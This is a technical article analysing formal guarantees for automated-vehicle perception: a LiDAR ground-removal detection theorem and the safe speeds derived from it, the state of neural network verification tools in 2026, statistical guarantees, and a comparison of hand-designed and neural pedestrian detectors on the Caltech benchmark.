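Theorem 1 covers every distance. Let H be the height of the sensor and ξ the angle of a beam below the horizontal. Beam r is the lowest beam that hits an obstacle at distance D, and beam r − 1 is the one below it, which hits the ground at G = H/tan ξ_(r−1). Beam r reaches the obstacle at the height

H_r = H − D · tan ξ_r,

and the next beam arrives at H_(r+1), calculated in the same way. On a flat road, the program detects an obstacle of height h with a vertical front if and only if one of these conditions is true:

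1. H_r ≤ h < H_(r+1), and arctan(H_r/(D − G)) is greater than the threshold.
2. h ≥ H_(r+1).

In the first case, only one beam hits the obstacle, and the rise from the last ground point must be steep enough for the detector to find it. The box at 30.5 metres did not meet this condition.

In the second case, at least two beams hit the obstacle, and the position of the last ground point no longer matters. The angle starts at 0° on the road, takes some value α_r at the first point on the obstacle, and reaches 90° at the second, because both points lie on a vertical surface. The two changes, α_r and 90° − α_r, add up to 90°, so at least one of them is 45° or more. The detector therefore finds the obstacle with any threshold below 45°.

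The size of the smallest obstacle that the program is certain to detect follows a sawtooth pattern with distance, jumping up each time a single beam is no longer enough. It rises overall because the beams spread out. With beams 0.3° apart, the vertical gap between them is about 16 centimetres at 30 metres and 31 centimetres at 60 metres. Bansal and colleagues use a straight line that never falls below the sawtooth as the bound, y ≥ ax + b. This bound is conservative, since the program also detects some obstacles below the line. For the Waymo sensor, the sawtooth itself stays under half a metre out to 75 metres in all the cases they plotted.

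### When the proof applies

One condition of the proof is that every beam that hits a solid surface within range returns enough light for the sensor to record it. Rain, fog, smoke and dust can break this condition, as can surfaces that are extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent. If the sensor records no return, the algorithm has no point to classify.

The obstacle must also be too wide to fit between two neighbouring beams. Its width must be at least its distance multiplied by the horizontal step, which is the angle between those beams in radians. For the Waymo sensor this is about 18 centimetres at 75 metres. The LiDAR that the group later used in simulations has a step of 1°, which requires 37 centimetres at 21 metres, and a pedestrian seen from the side may be narrower.

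Finally, at least one point in the column must lie on the ground in front of the obstacle, because the program compares everything with that first point. The lowest beam of the Waymo sensor reaches the road about 6.7 metres away, so the proof doesn't cover anything closer. Bansal and colleagues suggest mounting additional LiDARs low on the vehicle to cover this area.

They then relax the simplifying assumptions of the theorem:

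- **Sloping fronts.** The front of the obstacle may lean, but it must be steeper than the threshold. With a threshold of 10°, the program treats a ramp that rises at 8° as road.
- **Raised obstacles.** The obstacle may start above the ground. If the side of a semi-trailer begins 1.1 metres above the road, 20 metres ahead, the lower beams pass underneath and hit the road up to 20 metres behind it. The line from there to the first point on the trailer rises at only 3° or 4°, which is below the threshold. The program still detects the trailer because the next beam hits the same vertical side and the angle jumps to 90°.
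- **Hills.** A constant gradient makes no difference. If the gradient changes between the vehicle and the obstacle, the formula depends on where the change begins.
- **Measurement noise.** If the sensor's range error has a known limit, the angle has one too. With an error of up to 2 centimetres, the angle for the box at 30 metres lies between about 24° and 33°, still well above the threshold.

Each extension relaxes one assumption and keeps the others, so no single formula covers a raised obstacle that lies beyond a change in gradient and is measured with noise. The published curves of minimum height also leave out noise. An engineer could combine the formulas, but would need a new derivation.

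A more serious gap is that the proof covers only the classification of points. Depth Clustering then groups the obstacle points into objects, draws a box around each group and filters out noise. Bansal and colleagues use these steps in their later system, Perception Simplex, and acknowledge that the model does not cover them. A filter that deletes very small groups, for example, could remove an obstacle that only one beam hit, even though the theorem guarantees that the algorithm classifies that point correctly. The proof also applies only to the algorithm's equations, and an error in the C++ program that the vehicle would run could break the guarantee. Formally verifying that program would be a separate task.

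Even so, a detection bound of this kind is much more than the camera functions provide. In clear air, the ground-removal step can miss an object only if it is low, narrow, nearly flat, very close or made of an unusual material. A safety engineer can check each of these possibilities against the objects expected on a given road.

### From detection distance to speed

A guaranteed detection distance also limits the speed. Before the brakes take effect, a vehicle travelling at speed v covers the distance vL, where L is the delay. It then needs v²/(2a) to stop at a deceleration of a. If D is the guaranteed detection distance minus a safety margin, the vehicle can stop in time as long as

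D ≥ vL + v²/(2a).

Solving this for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = √(a²L² + 2aD) − aL.

The last term belongs outside the square root, because aL is a speed and everything under the root is a speed squared.

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues calculate a maximum speed of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h, for a simulated car. They assume a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds, a safety margin of 0.1 metres and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, representing the back of a sedan. At this speed, the formula gives D = 21.1 metres, so the guarantee extends to only about 21 metres, although the LiDAR has a range of 100 metres.

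The reason is the spacing of the beams. The simulated LiDAR spreads 32 beams over 41.4°, an average of 1.3° apart, which leaves a vertical gap of about half a metre between beams at 21 metres. At that distance, an obstacle 0.75 metres high may receive only one beam. A denser sensor would raise the limit. If an obstacle half a metre high is detectable at 75 metres, as the noise-free curves for the Waymo sensor indicate, the same car could drive at 33.4 m/s, or 120 km/h.

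The delay of 0.01 seconds covers only computing, and it is shorter than the 0.038 seconds that Bansal and colleagues measured as the worst-case running time of the obstacle detector alone. A real vehicle must also wait for the next scan and for the brake pressure to build up. A wet road reduces the deceleration. The table shows the effect of a total delay of half a second and of an assumed wet-road deceleration of 5 m/s².

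| Conditions | D | a | L | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published example | 21.1 m | 7.5 m/s² | 0.01 s | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| Longer delay | 21.1 m | 7.5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 14.4 m/s (52 km/h) |
| Wet road | 21.1 m | 5 m/s² | 0.01 s | 14.5 m/s (52 km/h) |
| Wet road and longer delay | 21.1 m | 5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 12.2 m/s (44 km/h) |
| Haze, dry road | 9.9 m | 7.5 m/s² | 0.01 s | 12.1 m/s (44 km/h) |

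A car that kept to the dry-road limit of 17.71 m/s on the wet road would need 31.5 metres to stop. If it detected the obstacle at 21.1 metres, it would hit the obstacle at about 10 m/s, or 37 km/h, even if the perception worked as proved. The system therefore has to know how well the vehicle can currently brake. Bansal and colleagues note that the speed limit can be adjusted to the operating conditions. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), a follow-up on air taxis, points out that the original design assumes the vehicle's control capabilities stay constant.

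The safety margin of 0.1 metres is also much smaller than the distance error that the group allows in its tests, which is 10 centimetres plus 5% of the distance, or almost 1.2 metres at 21 metres. A margin of that size would lower the published limit only slightly, to 17.3 m/s.

Haze has a larger effect. Bansal and colleagues use a rule of thumb in which the LiDAR's range is inversely proportional to how strongly the air weakens the beam. With typical values, haze would cut the simulated LiDAR's range to a tenth, or 10 metres, and dense fog would cut it to a hundredth, or 1 metre. The algorithm could not calculate a safe speed in dense fog, because the lowest beam reaches the road 3.9 metres away and there would be no ground point to start from. The rule is probably too pessimistic, since nearer objects return more light even in clear air. But it does not account for false early returns,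 in which the fog itself reflects the pulse.

The speed limit guarantees safety only for stationary obstacles and those moving away. The detection theorem also applies to moving obstacles, because the program treats each scan separately, but an approaching vehicle covers part of the distance available for stopping. If another car approaches at 10 m/s and the system detects it at 21.1 metres, the automated vehicle can stop before they meet only if it is driving no faster than about 10.3 m/s (37 km/h), and the other car can still hit it after it stops.

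The calculation also needs a minimum obstacle height, which Bansal and colleagues leave to regulation. A limit of 0.75 metres excludes a lost tyre lying flat or a person lying on the road. A lower limit would include them but reduce the detection distance and the speed.

### The test on Waymo recordings

To test the detector on real data, Bansal and colleagues randomly selected 16 clear-weather scenes from the 202 in the dataset's validation set. The scenes included highways, city streets and residential areas with pedestrians. The threshold was 10°.

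| Step | Labelled objects |
|---|---|
| All vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects | 98,224 |
| Beyond the first ground point | 93,030 |
| Posing a collision risk | 7,565 |
| Accepted automatically as detected | 7,402 |
| Candidate misses | 163 |
| Candidate misses remaining after manual inspection | 0 |

The automatic comparison accepted 97.8% of the objects that posed a risk. Bansal and colleagues then looked at each of the 163 candidate misses in the LiDAR data. In 153 cases, they concluded that the label was wrong because the hand-drawn box was larger than the object or beside it. In one of these cases, the detection covered 73.5% of the blocked line, just short of the required 75%. The other 10 cases were consecutive frames of the same vehicle, which the algorithm had split into two boxes. The automatic comparison had rejected one of the boxes because of its distance. They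 counted all of these as detections.

Their explanations are plausible, since labels in large datasets contain errors of this kind. But the people who wanted to show that the detector works also judged its apparent failures, and they inspected only the candidates that counted against it. An independent check of the 163 cases, mixed with accepted ones so that the inspectors didn't know which were which, would be stronger evidence.

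The test is also smaller than its 7,565 objects suggest. The objects are not independent, because the same vehicle appears in frame after frame, as the 10 split detections show. If they were independent, finding all of them would show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one in 2,500. If each scene is counted as one unit instead, 16 scenes without a miss show with the same confidence only that fewer than about 17% of such scenes contain one. The strength of the evidence lies between these two figures.

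The test also provides little evidence about the limit that the theorem describes. Nearly all vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists are taller than half a metre, and the theorem already guarantees that the program classifies objects of this height correctly within the sensor's range. Bansal and colleagues call the result unsurprising for this reason. The recordings do test whether the conditions of the proof hold on real roads in clear weather, for example whether dark or shiny cars return enough light, and whether the later grouping steps lose any obstacles. Testing the limit itself would require bricks, tyres and planks at measured distances, and testing the first condition would require rain and fog.

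### False alarms

The theorem specifies which obstacles the program must report but does not limit what else it may report, and the Waymo test counted only missed detections. A program that always reported a wall one metre ahead would pass that test perfectly, because the rules accept any underestimate of distance. Depth Clustering is obviously far better than that, but neither the proof nor the count of misses measures how much better.

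A low threshold makes false alarms more likely. So does the program's inability to classify objects, because it responds the same way to a plastic bag and a rock of the same size. If the threshold is lower than a sudden change in the road's gradient, the program reports the road itself as an obstacle. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) concede that their earlier design, which can respond to a missed obstacle only with a full stop, may substantially reduce a vehicle's performance even when its neural networks make no mistakes.

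Ground removal is the only step of Depth Clustering with a proof, and the steps that reduce false alarms come after it. Bansal and colleagues list extending the model to these later steps as future work. This would require proving that a filter never removes a real obstacle above the minimum height. A separate measurement would still be needed to find out how often the vehicle brakes when there is no obstacle.

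## Why is a neural network harder to verify, and how far has verification come?

The proof for Depth Clustering was possible because a box on the road has a height, a width and a distance, and because the rule that detects it is a single comparison of angles. A similar proof for a camera network is harder for three reasons. First, nobody can write down which pixel patterns are a pedestrian, so there is no precise statement to prove. Second, even where a precise statement exists, checking it exactly may take too long to be practical. Third, perception networks are very large. The image classifier VGG-16, the largest network in the test problems of *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), has 138 million weights.

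### The missing specification

A formal proof about a neural network must state which set of inputs it covers. If the network has five inputs, such as the speeds and bearings of two aircraft, an engineer can define the set by giving a range for each input. But an engineer can't define the set of camera images that show a road bending to the right by giving a range for each pixel.

According to *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019), if the engineer gives up on defining which images are realistic and allows every possible image, the verifier always finds a counterexample. Experts reject these counterexamples because no camera on a road would record such images, for example ones without any texture.

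Hand-designed camera functions also lack a full specification. For example, the rules in the Mobileye patent application contain no definition of a vehicle that could be used to prove them correct. Depth Clustering does not have this problem because its task can be described geometrically. The lack of a specification therefore comes from the task of recognising things in images, whichever kind of program does it.

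One way around the problem is to generate the images with a network. In a set of problems that Ali Arjomandbigdeli and others proposed for the competition, the generator takes five numbers, the distance to a vehicle ahead and four describing the surroundings, and produces a camera image. A second network then estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats the two as one large network and checks that the estimated distance matches the input distance within a small tolerance. The input ranges are easy to specify because there are only five numbers, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. These are 32 or 64 pixels square, and nobody has proved that they include what a real camera would see.

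### Why exact proofs can take so long

Many perception networks are built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the neuron is "on") or zero if it is not (the neuron is "off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear formula, and standard software can find its highest and lowest values. Verification is hard because n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on–off patterns. Even the tiny ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have 300 neurons each, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) patterns.

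Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case.

A logic puzzle shows why networks belong in this group. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron

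ReLU(b − a − c)

gives 1 when the clause is broken (a = 0, b = 1, c = 0) and 0 in every other case. With one such neuron per clause, the sum of their outputs is zero only if the values satisfy the whole list. Two more neurons per variable can rule out values between 0 and 1. Anyone who can determine whether the sum ever reaches zero has therefore solved the puzzle. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables, as a test of whether the verifiers make mistakes.

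This result is about the worst case, so some networks may still be easy to check. Hand-written code can be just as hard, because a programmer can express the same puzzle with ordinary if-statements. Programs with unrestricted loops are even harder, since no general method can decide what all of them will do, whereas an exact check of a ReLU network always finishes eventually.

### Bounding the output

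Verifiers avoid checking most on–off patterns individually by calculating a range that is certain to contain the output. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each neuron's value with a lower and an upper limit.

Take two pixels, a and b, whose brightness can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A network with two hidden neurons calculates

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a − b), y = h₁ − h₂

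and reports an obstacle if y is greater than 0.7. The sum a + b lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and so does h₁. The difference a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.2. The lowest possible y is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is below 0.7, and the method cannot prove that the network always reports the obstacle.

In fact y never falls below 0.8. To reach 0.6, pixel a would have to be 0.4 in the first neuron and 0.6 in the second at the same time. The method allows this because it keeps only the two ranges and loses the fact that both depend on a.

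A verifier can recover the connection by keeping the formulas and splitting the problem into two cases. If a is no greater than b, then h₂ = 0 and y = a + b, which is at least 0.8. If a is greater than b, then y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which is also at least 0.8, so the property holds in both cases. This splitting is called branch and bound. The program α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, combines it with linear formulas that limit each neuron's output from above and below. Each neuron it has to split can double the number of cases.

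The loss grows with depth because every layer starts from the exaggerated ranges of the one before. Suppose each layer computes the sum and the difference of its two inputs, with constants added so that all neurons stay on. After two layers, the original inputs p and q have become 2p and 2q, plus constants, so the true ranges are twice as wide as at the start. Interval bound propagation doubles the width at each layer, so its ranges are four times as wide as at the start. After ten layers its ranges are 32 times wider than the true ones, so a wide computed range is not evidence that a network behaves badly.

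### What a robustness proof covers

Since nobody can define the set of all pedestrian images, most proofs start from a single labelled image and allow a small change to every pixel. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) state the property to be proved for a network N that outputs a position. If no pixel of an image x differs from the original x₀ by more than ε, then no coordinate of N(x) may differ from that of N(x₀) by more than δ. For a classifier, the class must stay the same.

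If the network is right about the original image, such a proof shows that it remains right for every image in the set, which testing could not establish. This rules out errors caused by sensor noise or deliberate manipulation up to the size ε. But the proof applies only near that one image, so a proof for one pedestrian does not show that the network will recognise another. A network that always answers "road clear" would also pass, because its answer never changes.

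The permitted changes are also small compared with those that occur on a road. Many proofs allow brightness changes of 1 to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If a pedestrian in a dark coat with a brightness of 60 moves one pixel sideways in front of a wall with a brightness of 200, the pixels along the edge of the coat change by 140. One group of competition problems covers camera movement, but only shifts of about 0.01 millimetres and rotations of about 0.00025°. With the 740-pixel focal length used earlier for the distance calculations, such a rotation moves the image by 0.003 pixels, while a 1° dip of the vehicle's nose moves it by 13 pixels.

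Konstantin Kaulen measured how often proofs of this kind succeed. He trained six image classifiers by a method that makes them easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels square in ten classes, the standard-sized networks gave these results:

| Permitted change per pixel | Correct answers | Correct and proved robust | Verifier ran out of time |
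|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 255 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 8 of 255 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

Networks trained without regard to provability classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly, so the guarantee reduces accuracy. Provable stability would not justify a vehicle missing more pedestrians.

### A small network on a Lego road

Bukhari and colleagues at Maynooth University in Ireland tried to verify a driving network with the tools available to an ordinary engineer. They used a small robot car on a track of Lego road plates, took 385 images, and trained a network to find the centre of the track. To make verification feasible, they reduced the images to 112 × 112 greyscale pixels and kept the network to about 234,000 weights. They trained one version in the normal way and another with a penalty whenever a small change to the image changed the network's output too much.

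Most of the verifiers did not reach an answer. The study found α,β-CROWN unsuitable without modification because the network outputs a position instead of a class. Of four other verifiers, two did not support the network's operations, one stopped with an error and one returned "unknown".

The Matlab toolbox NNV did produce bounds. For a change of 0.001 in the normalised brightness, about a quarter of one grey level if the scale runs from 0 to 1, the bounds on the track centre's horizontal position were pixels 9 and 107. For a change of 0.01, the range was the entire image. The bounds were no better for the version with the additional penalty, although it had satisfied the robustness requirement much more often in tests during training.

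Bukhari and colleagues see these bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. The bounds alone don't establish this, because they may be as exaggerated as those in the two-neuron example. Finding an image that, when changed by no more than 0.01, makes the network put the track centre in the wrong place would be evidence of sensitivity.

Some of the difficulties also came from the particular tools used. The network used max-pooling, which keeps the largest value from each small group, and a smooth function called tanh at its output. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list both among the functions that the α,β-CROWN software supports, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The remaining problem, which Bukhari and colleagues emphasise, is that verification usually applies near images already in the dataset and gives no real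 guarantee for others.

### What the tools could do in 2026

The annual competition runs all verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In 2025, eight teams entered, of which one withdrew, and the main track had 16 groups of problems. In 2026, the results list 13 tools and 24 groups. The problems closest to vehicle perception give an idea of the scale:

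| Task | Weights | Image size in pixels | Permitted change | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect objects (reduced YOLOv2) | – | 52 × 52, colour | Small noise on the image | 72 |
| Classify traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 1 to 15 brightness levels | 45 |
| Recognise objects as the camera moves | 0.5–7.4 million | 32 × 56, colour | About 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 100 |
| Estimate distance in generated images | 0.5–68 million | 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 | Small ranges of five numbers | 21 |
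| Classify photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 224 × 224, colour | From one pixel to all of them | 18 |

The object detector is a version of the widely used YOLOv2 network whose main part the α,β-CROWN team replaced with a much smaller one. It is required to still report the same object with sufficient confidence in at least one predicted box after the image changes. This requirement excludes a missed detection but, like the theorem for Depth Clustering, does not limit false alarms. The images contain about 2,700 pixels, compared with about 230,000 for the lane network of Pan and colleagues.

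The traffic-sign networks are easier to store and run than ordinary ones because nearly all their weights are +1 or −1. Two of the three classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly. The proofs cover three images per network.

In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. This total is a poor guide to performance on road scenes, because almost a third of the problems concern two small networks that classify sentences, and the 209 unsolved problems outnumber all the object-detection and traffic-sign problems together. Proposers also choose the size of the permitted change, and several removed problems that were too easy.

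Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months, with the AI system Claude writing the code. Capable verifiers are evidently becoming easier to build, but a verifier is a program and can be wrong. The organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. In the longer term, they want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

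Rounding is another source of error. Many verification methods treat the network's numbers as exact, but the computer running the network rounds them. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an answer very close to the limit can depend on which software performs the calculation.

### Proving a property of the last layers only

Cheng and colleagues studied a network that Audi had developed as a standby system. It takes a camera image and calculates the next point and direction for the vehicle to follow. They wanted to prove a property about roads rather than pixel noise, such as that the network never steers far to the left if the road bends strongly to the right.

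People can easily tell whether a road in an image bends to the right, but they can't define this in terms of pixels. Cheng and colleagues therefore used human labels to train a small additional classifier, which detects a right bend from the values of neurons close to the network's output. The verifier then has to analyze only the last few layers, not the millions of pixels or the rest of the network. It checks whether any combination of neuron values is classified as "bends right" but makes the network steer far left.

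The verifier also needs to know which neuron values can occur. Limits calculated for all possible images would be far too wide, so Cheng and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron on the training images, which came from one section of the A9 motorway in Germany. Where these ranges were still too wide, they added limits on the difference between neighbouring neurons. The proof holds only while the values stay within these limits, so a monitor must check them as the vehicle drives and warn if any limit is broken.

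With this method they proved that the network never outputs a suggestion to steer far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never outputs a suggestion to drive straight on, and they suspect that the network itself is the reason. The second property is more useful to a driver, because a vehicle that drives straight on in a bend leaves the road.

They also found that the method does not work for some conditions. A classifier they trained to recognise traffic in the neighbouring lane did little better than chance. A network that outputs only a driving direction tends to discard other information before its last layers, so the neuron values there no longer show whether the neighbouring lane has traffic.

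The proof also assumes that the additional classifier is always correct. If it misses a right-hand bend, the proof does not cover that image. Cheng and colleagues use γ for the probability of such a miss and reduce their claim to a statistical guarantee of 1 − γ. If one image in ten shows a right-hand bend and the classifier misses 2% of them, γ is 0.2%. At 25 images per second, that is one uncovered image every 20 seconds on average. These are probably the most dangerous images, because the classifier and the steering output rely on the same early layers. If those layers encode a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, the vehicle steers the wrong way and the proof does not apply.

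Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, moved the calculation of bounds into training. His network finds the centre of the vehicle's lane in images from TuSimple, a public lane dataset. He sets a tolerance for the output because human labels are inexact. When he marked the same image twice, the results often differed by 10 pixels in an image 1,280 pixels wide. During training, the program allows the values in a late layer to vary by up to κ, calculates the resulting range of outputs, and penalises any part of that range outside the tolerance.

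If the penalty falls to zero, Cheng's guarantee also covers some images outside the training set. If an image's late-layer values are within κ of a training image's, the network's answer will be within the tolerance of that training image's label. A computer can check this condition while the vehicle is driving, but nobody can say in advance which roads will meet it. Two images can also have similar late-layer values even though their lane centres differ, so if the early layers miss a faded marking, the guaranteed answer can be wrong.

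### Replacing the network with its error rates

Another approach is to analyse how the network's mistakes affect the vehicle, without examining the inside of the network. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera image, and a controller steers accordingly. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and turn no more than 35° away from it.

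They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three (straight, left and right), then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it confused one band with another. The network recognised a left heading in 95.7% of the images that showed one, but a right heading in only 51.6%. These percentages replace the camera and the network in a model of the whole system, and a program called PRISM calculates the probability that the aircraft eventually breaks one of the limits.

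Two steps of the calculation can be done by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. According to the published percentages, the controller has a 27% chance of first turning right unnecessarily. If it does, the aircraft is then right of the line and heading right, and the controller has a 3.7% chance of turning right again. In this simplified model, a second right turn exceeds the permitted angle, so the probability of exceeding it this way is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%.

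PRISM handled 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second, and a network with a thousand times as many weights would take no longer, because only the number of bands matters. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of test images. This was much slower, and they could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

To get this result, Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are representative and that conditions do not change later. In their model, the error at each step is also independent of the last, but low sun that causes one wrong estimate will probably cause the next one too, so the true chance of a second wrong turn could be well above 3.7%. They also left out confusions that never occurred in the data when they calculated the confidence intervals. The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but that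 is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 700.

An engineer would need far more than 15 combinations of bands to describe the traffic around a car. The method does suit lane keeping, where the controller mostly needs position and heading.

### Statistical guarantees

The taxiway study provides a probability for the complete system rather than certainty about each image. Conformal prediction provides a similar guarantee for a single network. An engineer takes, for example, 999 labelled images that were not used in training, measures the network's error on each, and sorts the errors by size. If the 950th smallest error is 12 pixels, the error on the next image will be no more than 12 pixels with a probability of at least 95%. The calculation works for a network of any size and does not use its weights. The NNV toolbox includes a verification method based on this idea. Kaulen and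 colleagues say that the method scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

The guarantee assumes that the next image comes from the same source as the 999. If the engineer collected those images in summer, the guarantee does not apply to snow. It is also an average over all conditions. If 10% of the images show night scenes, the network could stay within 12 pixels on 99% of the daytime images and only 59% of the night ones, and still reach 95% overall. An engineer can do the calculation separately for day and night, but each additional condition needs its own images.

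A 95% guarantee is far too weak for detecting obstacles. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) aim for much lower error rates in driverless freight trains. They analyse the network's layers mathematically and divide the possible input images into classes according to how the network processes them. Statistical tests based on these classes then estimate the remaining error probability, with an upper confidence limit. They argue that looking inside the network is essential, because otherwise nobody can show that the tests have exercised all of it.

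They calculate that obstacle detection for the whole train can achieve a hazard rate below one per 10 million hours, even with cameras alone. The design uses three modules, each with two channels, and all three must agree before the train accepts the result. The calculation applies to speeds up to 120 km/h and assumes that the redundant channels fail independently.

This assumption has a large effect. Suppose each of three modules misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion cases. If just 1% of the misses have a cause that affects all three, such as fog, they fail together at least once in 100,000 cases, which is 10,000 times as often. Fog would affect all three cameras on the same train, so a designer would need different kinds of sensor, or evidence that shared causes of failure are extremely rare.

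### Impossible, impractical or not yet done

The statement that neural networks "cannot" be analysed, which Bansal and colleagues come close to making, combines several claims. Nobody can prove that a camera function recognises every pedestrian as long as nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, and this also holds for hand-written functions. A method that quickly verifies every ReLU network is also almost certainly impossible, but a vehicle needs a proof for only one network.

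Exact proofs are currently impractical for full-size camera images when the pixel changes are as large as those between one moment and the next. This limit shifts as verifiers get faster. Some of the original checks on the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks took days, and others did not finish, whereas the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per check. But faster verifiers would only extend the range of permitted pixel changes, and an engineer would still have to relate those changes to conditions on real roads.

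Some proofs may be feasible, although none of these studies attempted them. A small network could take the 64 distances in one LiDAR column and decide whether an obstacle is present. The detectability model already defines which boxes the network would have to report. On a flat road, the inputs can be calculated from geometry. A beam that hits the ground in front of the box always measures the same distance, and a beam that hits the box measures a distance proportional to how far away the box is. For beams above the box, the proof could allow a wide range of distances to cover whatever stands behind it. With 64 inputs and a few hundred neurons, such a network would be smaller than many that verifiers already handle.

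If the proof failed, the verifier could return an example of a box that the network misses, and the engineer could retrain the network. If the proof succeeded, the network would have the same kind of guarantee as Depth Clustering, under the same conditions. Training might also reduce false alarms.

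## What do hand-designed functions miss that neural networks detect?

The guarantee for Depth Clustering covers solid objects that LiDAR pulses hit. It does not help a vehicle find a lane or recognise that a figure at the kerb is a person who may step out. Engineers mostly rely on cameras for these tasks, and the only way to compare hand-designed functions with neural networks is to run both on the same labelled images.

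### Pedestrians on the Caltech benchmark

The Caltech benchmark has the longest record of such comparisons. It consists of 2.5 hours of video from a car in Los Angeles, with about 350,000 labelled boxes around some 2,300 people. The standard test counts only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and less than 35% hidden. Testers vary the detector's threshold so that false alarms range from one per 100 images to one per image, then average the share of people it misses across that range.

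*Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 40 detectors on the Caltech pedestrian benchmark. The Viola–Jones detector, which adds up brightness over rectangles, missed 95% of the people. Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) lowered the miss rate to about 68%, and a 2009 detector that added colour to the gradient directions lowered it to 56.3%. Choosing better areas over which to add up these values lowered it to 50.2%. Training that last detector on Caltech images instead of an older photo collection lowered its miss rate to 34.8%, so changing the examples helped nearly as much as the two design changes after HOG combined.

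Part-based models use separate templates for parts of the body, which can shift relative to each other as a person moves. In 2014 the best of these models missed about 37% of people, roughly the same as the best neural networks. Omran and colleagues saw no clear evidence that networks were good at learning features for this task. Their own detector achieved a record miss rate of 22.5% by combining hand-designed features with motion between images and a detector for pairs of people.

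Networks overtook these methods within two years. *Checkerboards*, the best detector with hand-designed features, reached 18.5% in 2015. A year later, *Is Faster R-CNN Doing Well for Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) reported 9.6% without any hand-designed features. The table combines results from *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2020) with newer ones from *Pedestrian Detection based on Visible Guided Occlusion Handling* (Huang, Chiu and Su, 2025), which lists them alongside its own network, VGPD.

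| Detector | Kind | Missed, mostly visible people | Missed, 35–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACF | Hand-designed features, trained decision trees | 44.2% | 90.2% |
| Checkerboards | Hand-designed features, trained decision trees | 18.5% | 77.5% |
| DeepParts | Network combined with other methods | 11.9% | 60.4% |
| AR-Ped | Network | 6.5% | 48.8% |
| TLL-TFA | Network using several successive images | 7.4% | 28.7% |
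| LSFM (2023) | Network | 3.1% | 35.8% |
| MTOM (2024) | Network | 2.0% | 38.6% |
| VGPD (2025) | Network | 3.4% | 27.7% |

Part of the improvement in the lower rows comes from better labels. In *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016) found missing people, false labels and badly placed boxes in the original data and relabelled it. Tested on the corrected labels, Checkerboards misses 15.8% of people, and a similar detector also trained on them misses 13.0%. LSFM, a neural network, misses 3.1% on the corrected labels, at most about a quarter as many as the best hand-designed features.

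None of the detectors in the table is entirely hand-designed. A typical detector in the Checkerboards family has 2,048 small decision trees with three comparisons each, and training determined all 6,144 comparisons. An engineer can explain what each feature measures but cannot calculate which people the trees will miss. Neural networks therefore replaced detectors that were already very hard to analyse.

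### How good is 2%?

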